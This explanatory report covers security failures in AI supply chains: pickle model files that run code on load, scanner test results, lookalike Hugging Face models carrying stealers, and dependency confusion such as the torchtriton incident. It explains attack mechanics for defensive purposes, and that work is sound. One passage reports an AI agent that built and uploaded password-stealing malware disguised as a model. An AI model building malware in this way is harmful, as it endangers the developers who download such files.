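# Old Software Security Failures in Machine-Learning Pipelines, and What Their History Predicts for AI Supply Chains

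## What is an AI supply chain, and which older software failures does it inherit?

A software supply chain is all the outside components, tools and services used to make and deliver a piece of software. Programmers usually download libraries that strangers wrote, add their own code, and use automated services to package and publish the result. An AI supply chain is the same thing for an AI system, with its models and datasets included. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of the security problems that developers of AI projects report, describes the older chain as mainly source code that other code depends on, and the newer one as adding models, datasets and specialized development platforms. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published jointly with the cyber agencies of seven other countries, lists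 the parts of an AI supply chain as data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

Attackers target supply chains because one bad component reaches everyone who installs it. They learned this from ordinary software, and many of their attacks on machine-learning systems exploit the kinds of failures that programmers encountered years earlier and had sometimes already documented how to fix. Following one project from start to finish shows where these failures occur.

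### A small project from start to finish

Suppose a developer at a small firm wants a program that sorts customer complaints by topic. She opens a notebook, a document in which code runs one piece at a time, and types `pip install transformers`. The command contacts PyPI, a public registry from which tools download Python packages by name. The package she asked for is a dependency of her project, meaning a component made by someone else that the project needs. The command also automatically fetches that package's own dependencies, which are called transitive dependencies. She now has many packages that can run on her machine with her permissions. She is trusting the people who operate PyPI to send the right files, and she is trusting everyone who can publish a new version of any of those packages. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a study of Python libraries written to need no outside packages,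 counts maintainer accounts because whoever takes over one could insert code into every project that depends on that maintainer's packages.

Next she needs a model. Training one from scratch would cost far too much, so she goes to Hugging Face, a model hub where people publish and download models and datasets. It hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Her download is mostly weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It usually also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes, and sometimes Python code. An attacker can use any of these. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model repository can include code that runs at load time, and that a doctored tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split. Some weight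 files can also start a program when she opens them. Here she trusts the uploader, the hub, and whoever trained the earlier model that the uploader started from.

The dataset, several thousand labeled complaints, comes from the same hub. Now she also trusts the people who collected the complaints, those who labeled them, and those who wrote the scripts that cleaned the text. This link is looser than the package link. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an outside data source can change its content or format without a new version number to alert its users.

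She then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on her own, smaller dataset. The training runs on a cloud company's machines, where she rents a graphics processor (GPU), and depends on a framework such as PyTorch and on Nvidia's drivers and libraries. If she trains only an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the base model, it works properly only with the exact base model she used, and no package manager checks that the two match.

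Finally, she publishes her program as a container image, a single file that bundles it with everything it needs to run. A build pipeline, the automated service that turns source code into a published release, assembles the image. The image starts from a base image that another company made, and other layers may install packages from several registries. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no single list declares everything that ends up inside. The pipeline also holds the passwords and keys she publishes with, so anyone who controls it can publish as her. Once strangers download her container, she is a supplier too, and they are trusting everyone she trusted as well as her.

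The people who download it can check it using hashes, digital signatures and provenance. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. A digital signature proves that the holder of a given key or identity approved the file. Provenance is a record of where an artifact (any file that a pipeline produces or consumes) came from and how it was made. New Zealand's NCSC cautions that hashes and signatures confirm only that data matches what its source published, and don't cover anything that happened to it before publication. If someone tampered with the complaints before the developer downloaded them, every downstream hash will still match.

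### How large the chain is

Cesarano and Monperrus measured something closer to a full-size system than the complaint sorter. They listed the jobs that a production AI system needs software for, such as running the training, storing documents for search and serving the model to users. With a language model's help, they gathered candidate open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. That left 48 projects, each at one fixed version. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rose to 11,508 packages when the package managers included indirect dependencies. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages behind them another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Each line in the projects an operator chooses therefore brings in nearly four lines of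 dependency code that the operator did not choose.

Cesarano and Monperrus chose the 48 projects in this stack, and probably no company runs exactly that set. Another reasonable selection would give a different total. The count is also too low in places, because they did not trace the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++ and left out software that a program needs only while running, such as GPU drivers. More importantly, the 392 million lines cover only the part of the AI supply chain that looks like ordinary software, which excludes weights and datasets.

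The count does show how many places problems can enter and where those places cluster. Shared infrastructure (containers, build services, monitoring) accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and most of the transitive dependencies. Because it is shared, one compromised component can affect data, training and serving at once. Dependency depth also matters. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) covers about 4.1 million releases in the main registry for Java packages. Only 1% had a known vulnerability of their own, but another 46.8% inherited at least one from a dependency.

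The 46.8% figure does not measure the share of releases that an attacker could break into, because a program can include a flawed library and never call the flawed part. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, tested how often this happens for a sample of known flaws in compiled libraries. They found 3,831 Python packages that required a vulnerable version of some dependency, but only 312 whose code could reach the vulnerable function. Most of the gap came from Pillow, a popular image library. 3,424 packages required a vulnerable version of it, and 104 could reach the flaw. Even those 312 are not all exploitable, since an attacker may also need to control the function's input. The ratio might be quite different for other flaws, and this kind of analysis can miss some paths through the code, but a twelvefold difference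 is large enough that a raw package count should not be used as a measure of risk.

Vulnerability counts can also be too low, because many scanners skip copies of compiled libraries bundled inside packages. The same researchers found that about 2% of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages contain such copies, which affect 28% of the packages through dependencies. Installing the package scppin, for example, also installs igraph, which contains a copy of the library libxml2 that was taken from a Red Hat or CentOS system and has a known flaw. A short list of known flaws may also only mean that few people have looked. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 machine-learning containers and found that up to 80% of some consisted of unneeded material, yet very few published vulnerabilities concerned the machine-learning packages themselves. The paper called for more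 scrutiny of that code.

All of this applies to accidental bugs. Checking whether a program ever calls the bad function helps much less against malicious code, because the attacker chooses where to put the code and can use a script that runs during installation. The risk of such an attack depends mainly on how many people can publish into the dependency tree and how well they protect their accounts and build services.

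### Three precedents from ordinary software

The first precedent involved no attacker. left-pad was an eleven-line JavaScript package that padded the front of a piece of text to a given length. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the name of another of his packages, kik. On March 22, 2016, he withdrew all 273 of his packages, including left-pad, from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. npm, the company that ran the registry, reported that it soon saw hundreds of failures a minute and that the removal affected many thousands of projects. Many of the affected developers had presumably never heard of left-pad, because their projects depended on it only through other packages. Another programmer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but as version 1.0.0, and several popular tools depended on left-pad through a package that required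 exactly version 0.0.3. The failures continued until npm restored the original from a backup, two and a half hours after they began.

A trivial component that almost nobody had chosen could stop thousands of builds. A volunteer came to the rescue by taking over the heavily used package's name within ten minutes, but an attacker could have taken it just as quickly. npm later promised to make it harder to withdraw packages that others need, and to put placeholders on abandoned names.

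Two years later someone did take over a popular package, by asking for it. The package was event-stream, also written in JavaScript, which averaged about two million downloads a week according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. Its original author, dominictarr on GitHub, had lost interest and gave publishing rights to a volunteer. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), he wrote that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me" and that maintaining a popular package brings its maintainer nothing once it stops being fun. In September 2018 the new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which contained encrypted malicious code that could be decrypted only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code looked for Copay accounts holding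 more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to a server. Copay shipped the code in several releases. npm's security team learned of it on November 26, eleven weeks after the dependency was added.

Control of event-stream passed to a new person without a break-in, and most of the users who had decided to trust the package didn't notice. The developer with the complaint sorter could likewise miss a change of maintainer for any package in her dependency tree.

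SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The intruders put a malicious version of one Orion file into the company's software process before release. SolarWinds then signed the file with its genuine certificate, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The attackers then spied on a much smaller group, which included nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes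 federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

A customer who checked the signature before installing the update would have found it valid, because the file really did come from SolarWinds. The signature could not show what had happened inside the company before the file was signed. Customers who updated promptly, which is normally good advice, received the malware sooner.

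### The patterns and their older remedies

Government security agencies assume that old software threats carry over to AI. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners, for example, warn that typosquatting (registering a name that resembles a popular one) remains a danger for AI software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends adopting the established defenses largely unchanged, including signatures, hashes, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can damage) and bills of materials (machine-readable lists of an artifact's components). The table pairs each older failure with its machine-learning form and the remedy software developers already had. How well these remedies work for machine learning varies widely.

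| Older failure | Machine-learning form | Older remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a saved file runs code hidden in it | A model file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, calls functions while it loads | File formats that can hold only data; loading inside a sandbox |
| Misleading names, including names whose owner has left | Lookalike packages, models and hub accounts | Reserved names; placeholders for abandoned ones; checks on who owns an account |
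| Open-ended versions, so that "latest" means something new tomorrow | A model or dataset whose files change while its name stays the same | Pinning, which fixes one exact version, ideally by its hash; a lockfile that records the version of every dependency |
| A needed component disappears | The owner deletes a model or dataset; a provider retires a hosted model | Limits on withdrawing packages; local copies |
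| Malware in an official release | A bad version of a machine-learning library, published from its real account or build pipeline | Stronger logins for publishers; signed provenance; reproducible builds, which give an identical file from the same source in the same environment |
| Outside code that nobody reads | Deep dependency trees, ready-made container images, scripts shipped beside a model | Fewer dependencies; scans for known flaws; bills of materials |
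| Leaked keys and unprotected servers | Access keys left in notebooks; model servers that answer anyone | Scans for exposed keys; keys that expire quickly; logins switched on by default |

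## Why can opening a model file run someone else's program?

When the developer with the complaint sorter loads a model, her program turns a file on disk back into objects in memory, a step called deserialization. In most formats, this means reading values, the way an image viewer reads the color of each pixel. A file in Python's pickle format is instead a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions call functions chosen by whoever wrote the file.

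### How a pickle file runs

Python carries out the instructions on a stack machine, an interpreter that keeps intermediate results in a pile and works on whatever is at the top. Most instructions only create or arrange ordinary values such as numbers and lists. A few import or call functions, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025). GLOBAL reads two names from the file, a module (a unit of Python code) and a function inside it, then imports the function and puts it on the pile. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the pile, calls the function, and puts the result back. STOP ends loading and returns the top item as the loaded object.

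Here is what happens when Python loads a harmless pickle that counts the letters in a word.

| Instruction | What Python does | Pile afterward |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names `builtins` and `len` | Imports `len`, which measures length | `len` |
| Add a string | Puts the word "complaints" on the pile | `len`, "complaints" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the word as a set of arguments | `len`, ("complaints") |
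| REDUCE | Calls `len` on the word | 10 |
| STOP | Returns the top item | empty |

The program that loaded the file receives the number 10, which appears nowhere in the file. Python computed it by calling `len` during the load. GLOBAL is not limited to harmless functions like `len`. If the first row named a different function and the second held different text, the same five instructions could pass a command to the operating system, which would run it with all the permissions of the person who opened the file.

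Pickle can call functions during loading because some objects can't be saved as a plain list of values. For these objects, Python lets the author of a class define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose `Tensor` class keeps its weights in a separate file. Its `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights, with the file's name as its argument. When someone saves a model, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle. When someone else loads the model, Python calls that function. An attacker can write a `__reduce__` method that returns a different function, and Python can't check whether that function has anything to do with rebuilding a model.

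The call runs before the developer's program has an object to examine, so checking afterward that she received a proper model comes too late. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so she may never notice. An attacker can also delay the harm by replacing one of the model's methods, so that the hidden code runs only when she first uses the model. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a pickle file can also change objects that already exist in the running program, which an attacker could use to make a later instruction import a dangerous function without naming it directly.

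A user may not know that her model file contains a pickle. PyTorch puts its pickle inside a ZIP archive, and files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth can all contain pickles.

### Java and YAML had the same problem

Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle to 2011, when the researcher Marco Slaviero showed at the Black Hat security conference how to write malicious pickles. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of model scanners, notes the warning in Python's documentation that loading untrusted pickles can run arbitrary code.

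Java's version of the problem became notorious in 2015. An attacker who writes a saved Java object can choose which classes it uses but can't name an arbitrary function to call. Some classes, however, run their own code while Java rebuilds their objects. In January 2015 Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence showed how to chain such classes together from libraries that many companies already used, and released a tool that generated the files. That November, Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security published working attacks on several widely used business servers, including WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss and Jenkins. Input filters, which let a program list the classes it will accept, arrived in updates to older versions of Java in January 2017 and in Java 9 that September. For most uses, the application's developers still had to write the list themselves.

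PyYAML, a Python library that reads YAML settings files, took longer to fix. Its `load` function could create arbitrary Python objects. A safe alternative, `safe_load`, had existed for years, but many programmers typed the shorter name. In June 2018 the maintainers released version 4.1, which made `load` safe, but they soon withdrew it. Version 5.1, in March 2019, printed a warning when a program did not choose a loader and used a more restricted one by default, but researchers found ways around the restrictions. Version 6.0, in October 2021, finally required every call to `load` to specify a loader.

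By then pickle had become the usual way to share models. Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a description of them, in September 2022. PyTorch added a weights-only mode to `torch.load`, its loading function, in version 1.13, released on October 28, 2022, but developers had to switch it on (PyTorch, 2022). PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the default would change, and changed it in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). The safe option therefore arrived more than eleven years after the public warnings and took another 27 months to become the default.

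In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained the decision to users partly by citing an insider attack in which nobody had downloaded anything from a stranger. An intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had sabotaged training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into checkpoints, the files in which a training run saves its progress.

### How many models still use pickle

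Kellas and colleagues measured pickle's use on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file. People downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors 1.7 billion times. The pickle-only figure is probably the better guide to exposure, since someone who downloads a repository with both formats may never open the pickle file.

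Downloads have also grown. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between pickle implementations, cites a rise from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month for repositories with pickle models over the two years to March 2025. This increase may reflect the growth of Hugging Face more than any preference for pickle, since Kellas and colleagues' sample grew about sevenfold, from 2,296 repositories to 16,661.

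Qin and colleagues report the newest figure, which is much lower. They found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of every age and identified formats by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories and checked the doubtful files one by one. The difference between 44.9% and 9.3% therefore doesn't measure a fall in usage over about a year. The most likely explanation is that most people who publish a new model now choose another format, while old pickle models stay in heavy use.

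Publishers of the new pickle models include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model gets 7.2 million downloads a month. Pickle files also appear alongside files in safer formats. Kellas and colleagues found an extra pickle file recording the training settings in fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, models that their makers had released in safetensors.

### How many malicious models people have found

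Attackers upload malicious models, but these are a tiny share of the models on the hubs. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a tool called ModelShield. It loads and runs each model in a separate process and records its interactions with the operating system, such as opening files or network connections. They scanned 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope (a Chinese hub run by Alibaba) and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those they scanned there.

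Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. It stayed on the hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times before anyone detected it. The other gathered information about the machine and sent it out. The remaining 39 may well include tests and demonstrations, because security researchers upload those too.

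Earlier scans found similar rates. According to Ali and Case, MalHug found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. ModelTracer, which loads a model and monitors it for suspicious requests to the operating system, found 14 among 12,793. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The Next Web (2026) cites this total, along with more than 100 models that the security company JFrog found capable of running arbitrary code, as evidence that the problem has grown. Protect AI's total is weak evidence of growth because it includes anything that might be dangerous, even ordinary features that some harmless models use. Scans can greatly overstate the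 danger. In Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face's scan had labeled 21 of the popular pickle files "unsafe", and the researchers counted all 21 as false alarms.

### Scanners that look for forbidden calls

Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them and check the named functions against a list of dangerous ones. Loaders such as PyTorch's weights-only mode instead reject any function that isn't on a permitted list. Kellas and colleagues tested both approaches, ModelTracer, and their own loader, PickleBall, on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones.

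| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and looks for forbidden system requests | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | One list of permitted functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A list of permitted functions for each library | 0 | 51 |

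Of the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed, five used functions that were not on its list. This is hard to fix because Python and its popular libraries contain many functions that can end up running other code. Three more fetched their harmful part only while loading, so a scanner that never runs the file can't detect it. The test also favored scanners, since 82 of the 84 malicious files came from collections that other scanners had compiled.

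ModelScan caught 75 of Kellas and colleagues' 84 files (89%), but only 29% of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in 2026 among fresh uploads. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of the 41, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These percentages may overstate the scanners' performance, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield detected, and it can't detect hidden code that stays inactive while being observed.

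Scanners also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Those files were harder cases than average, since nearly all of them had no valid result from Hugging Face's own scan. But even among the 8,859 popular pickle files that did have one, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 with "caution". Developers who see that label on a third of pickle files will probably start to ignore it.

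Scanners also have bugs, and an attacker can test a file against public scanners before uploading it. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* reports three flaws that were unknown until the company found them. A scanner must also unpack a file the same way PyTorch does, or it may miss a pickle that PyTorch will load.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, gave ten scanning and loading tools a harder test. They devised three new ways of hiding malicious code and planted each in 1,000 real models. The most successful variant evaded detection 63% of the time on average across five open-source tools, but results varied widely between tools. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 1,000 files. Fickling caught all of them, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so its warnings mean very little. ModelTracer caught 821, and PyTorch's weights-only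 loading mode stopped only 39.

None of the five scanners that check uploads to Hugging Face flagged this variant in its basic form. Pradhan and colleagues correctly say that their attacks evaded four hubs, but this was mostly due to a lack of scanning. GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models, and OpenCSG, a smaller hub, has one that did not scan the uploaded files.

### Loaders that permit only known calls

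The weights-only mode refused all 2,000 files that used the other two ShadowPickle variants and all 84 malicious files in Kellas and colleagues' test. A list of permitted functions has a large advantage over a list of forbidden ones because it blocks any function that nobody thought about. The drawback is that this includes harmless functions.

The 95 harmless models that the weights-only mode refused came from four of the 16 libraries tested: flair, which processes text, PyAnnote, which processes audio, and two generations of YOLO, which recognizes objects in images. These libraries save custom objects that PyTorch's list does not cover along with the weights. The problem seems smaller across Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues analyzed 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219, or 15.4%, had at least one model the mode would refuse. People downloaded those 219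 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

A user whose model won't load can either add the missing functions to the list, after judging whether each one is safe, or switch the protection off. Some libraries switch it off for her. Flair's loading code disables the weights-only mode, so loading a flair model in the documented way uses unrestricted pickle, whatever PyTorch's default is. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) attributes the mode's low adoption to worries about compatibility.

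PickleBall still uses a permitted list but is designed to reject fewer harmless models. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model to identify the functions that type of model needs, and permits only those. If a file refers to any other function, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%) and rejected all 84 malicious ones. Of the 51 harmless models that failed to load, 44 were YOLO models, many of which failed because their files refer to the same code under inconsistent names. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading was typically less than 2% slower.

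PickleBall works only if the user knows which library and type of model to expect, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the tool could analyze them. They also did not rule out that an attacker could do harm by combining permitted functions in unexpected ways, though they knew of no such attack. Programmers who write their own restricted loaders often get them wrong, too, and *PickleFuzzer* cites research in which 25% of the projects studied had an insecure one.

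In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious model could run commands even when the loader's weights-only mode was on, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0, the same release that made the mode the default, and the database entry appeared eleven weeks later. A developer who had turned the mode on in 2023 therefore had much less protection than she thought.

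Other projects relied on the same promise. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, had fixed its own unsafe loading flaw by turning on weights-only mode. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, a copy of the follow-up warning, explains that the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, and that people who followed vLLM's installation manual got version 2.5.1.

A second flaw in the mode became public in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. The flaw was in how PyTorch checked the data it was reading, so a stricter list of allowed functions might not have prevented it. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. The mode is still useful despite two flaws in a few years, because an attacker needs a specific bug to get past it but can exploit ordinary pickle without one.

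### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors files don't name any functions to call, so a program that reads them doesn't have to decide which functions to allow. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The code that reads the file could still have a bug, but it is simple enough to check thoroughly, and Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits.

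Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face. In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, whose developers are working on using it inside PyTorch. Since version 2.13, released in July 2026, `torch.load` can open safetensors files directly (PyTorch, 2026). Before that, users had to install a separate library.

A format that holds only weights doesn't always spare developers from running a stranger's code, because a working model also needs code that defines its structure and how the weights are used. A well-known library usually provides that code, but sometimes the uploader ships custom Python code with the model, and the developer has to run it to use the model.

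Some frameworks describe the entire model, including its structure, in JSON, a plain text format for data. Keras, a popular framework with a setting called `safe_mode`, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, both advertise this as secure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six new vulnerabilities in the two, each of which let a malicious file run arbitrary code. JSON contains no code, but it can contain the name of a function, and if the loading program imports and calls that function, the result is the same as with pickle.

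Three of the six flaws were in Keras. Its loader did too little to check which functions a file named, so the Keras team restricted imports to trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found functions inside Keras that an attacker could misuse, including one that turned safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored `safe_mode=True`, without warning, when it opened files in its older HDF5 format. Google's security team, which handles such reports for Keras, declined to fix this flaw, saying it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to count as a security boundary. One of its members had earlier said that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras team fixed the flaw anyway.

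In two of the Skops flaws, the user reviewed one part of the file's description, but the loader acted on another. In the third, one Skops feature silently used joblib, which relies on pickle, to open files that were not in Skops's own format. The maintainers have since fixed all three.

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their demonstrations several weeks after the flaws became public. The two that used Skops's own file format received the overall label "Safe", even though none of Hugging Face's scanners supported that format. One scanner reported "No issue" when it should have reported that it could not assess the files. The scanners also flagged Keras models with a harmless custom layer as unsafe.

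Labels like these matter because people act on them. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people without telling them that the study was about security, and analyzed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running each of four short scripts on a scale from 1 to 10. For Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 with `safe_mode=False` to 7.8 with `safe_mode=True`, and the number of people worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch, the weights-only mode raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number of people worried fell from 28 to 13.

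The survey was small, and the researchers recruited through social media and direct contact, so the exact averages don't mean much. Still, respondents were more comfortable with PyTorch's unrestricted setting than with Keras's, although both let a file run arbitrary code, perhaps because `safe_mode=False` sounds more alarming than `weights_only=False`. With the protections on, they preferred Keras's safe mode, which Google's security team had told the researchers not to rely on. 39 of the 53 respondents said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with a built-in scanner, such as Hugging Face.

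## How do attackers get a package or model installed under a trusted name?

A safer file format limits what a model file can do on a developer's machine, but it doesn't show who made the file. When a developer runs `pip install transformers`, PyPI sends whatever the name's current owner has uploaded, without checking that the owner is the team the developer has in mind. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register packages on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Hugging Face puts the owner's name before the model's, as in `distilbert/distilgpt2`, and lets only one account hold each owner name, but that account may not belong to the organization its name suggests.

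Attackers can exploit people's trust in a package or model name in four ways, none of which requires a stolen password. They can claim a name on a public registry that resembles a well-known one, one that a company uses only internally, one that its owner has given up, or one that a language model made up.

### Lookalike names

In 2016, for his master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher tested what an attacker could gain when programmers mistype package names. He uploaded packages under misspelled names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Each contained a harmless script that reported back to him. More than 17,000 computers ran the script, many of them with administrator rights.

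People usually copy a model's name from a web page instead of typing it, so an impostor on a model hub does better to imitate the page than to rely on typos. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts that pose as known organizations. Two accounts can each publish a model called `privacy-filter`, so the attacker can use the model's exact name.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how an account called Open-OSS imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The account copied the model's description almost word for word, but told users to run a script from the repository. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the final stage was a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies,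 Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. Because the script fetched the command from an outside page, the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded two weeks earlier by another account, with nearly the same script and names borrowed from Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular models.

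The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the attacker had inflated both numbers, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. A real download harmed only Windows users who then ran the script. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* was therefore almost certainly wrong to report that the criminals had distributed their malware "to more than 240,000 computers".

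Other counts are far smaller. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The report is mainly about malware hidden in GGUF files, a common format for running language models on one's own computer, so five is not a count of every malicious model on the site. The title also makes the same mistake of treating every download as a victim.

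Attackers seem to fake popularity routinely. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign, uncovered by JFrog, that advertised video game cheats through 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web apps that the hub hosts) and 1,559 GitHub repositories. Some of the GitHub accounts traded about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, to make new repositories look established, according to *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (CyberSec24, 2026). These pages didn't imitate AI models, but they show how easily an attacker can inflate the numbers that a developer might use to choose between two models with similar names.

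Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes findings by the company Pluto Security about mass imitation on Hugging Face. People who thought they were running Qwen2, a Chinese language model, were mining cryptocurrency for someone else. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

In November 2026 a new account on Hugging Face published a fake model, "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the malware, and that fourteen seconds after the upload it ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's secrets. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second fake that had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging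 Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog's investigation found no sign of a real victim.

### Private names on a public registry

Many companies keep packages for internal use on a private index, a server that works like PyPI but serves only their own staff. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an outsider could get code installed at these companies by registering the same package names publicly. He collected internal names from files that companies had accidentally exposed and uploaded his own packages under those names, with high version numbers. Installers at Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies fetched his packages instead of the real ones. This attack, which he named dependency confusion, works even when users type the package name correctly.

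This happened to PyTorch in December 2022. PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds on a separate package index. These builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on the same index but had never registered on PyPI. The installation command made pip, Python's standard installer, check both the nightly index and PyPI. Someone then uploaded a different package named torchtriton to PyPI.

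From December 25, anyone who installed PyTorch's nightly build on Linux with pip received the stranger's copy. Pip gathers the copies it finds on every index and normally picks the one with the highest version number, so an attacker can get a copy installed by giving it a high number. PyTorch described this less exactly, as PyPI taking precedence over other indexes.

A program in the malicious package collected the machine's name, the username, the current folder and the environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. It also read the list of user accounts, the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, and the folder that holds SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more and sent everything it collected out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn domain names into IP addresses. The program ran only when other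 code imported the triton module, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package lost nothing.

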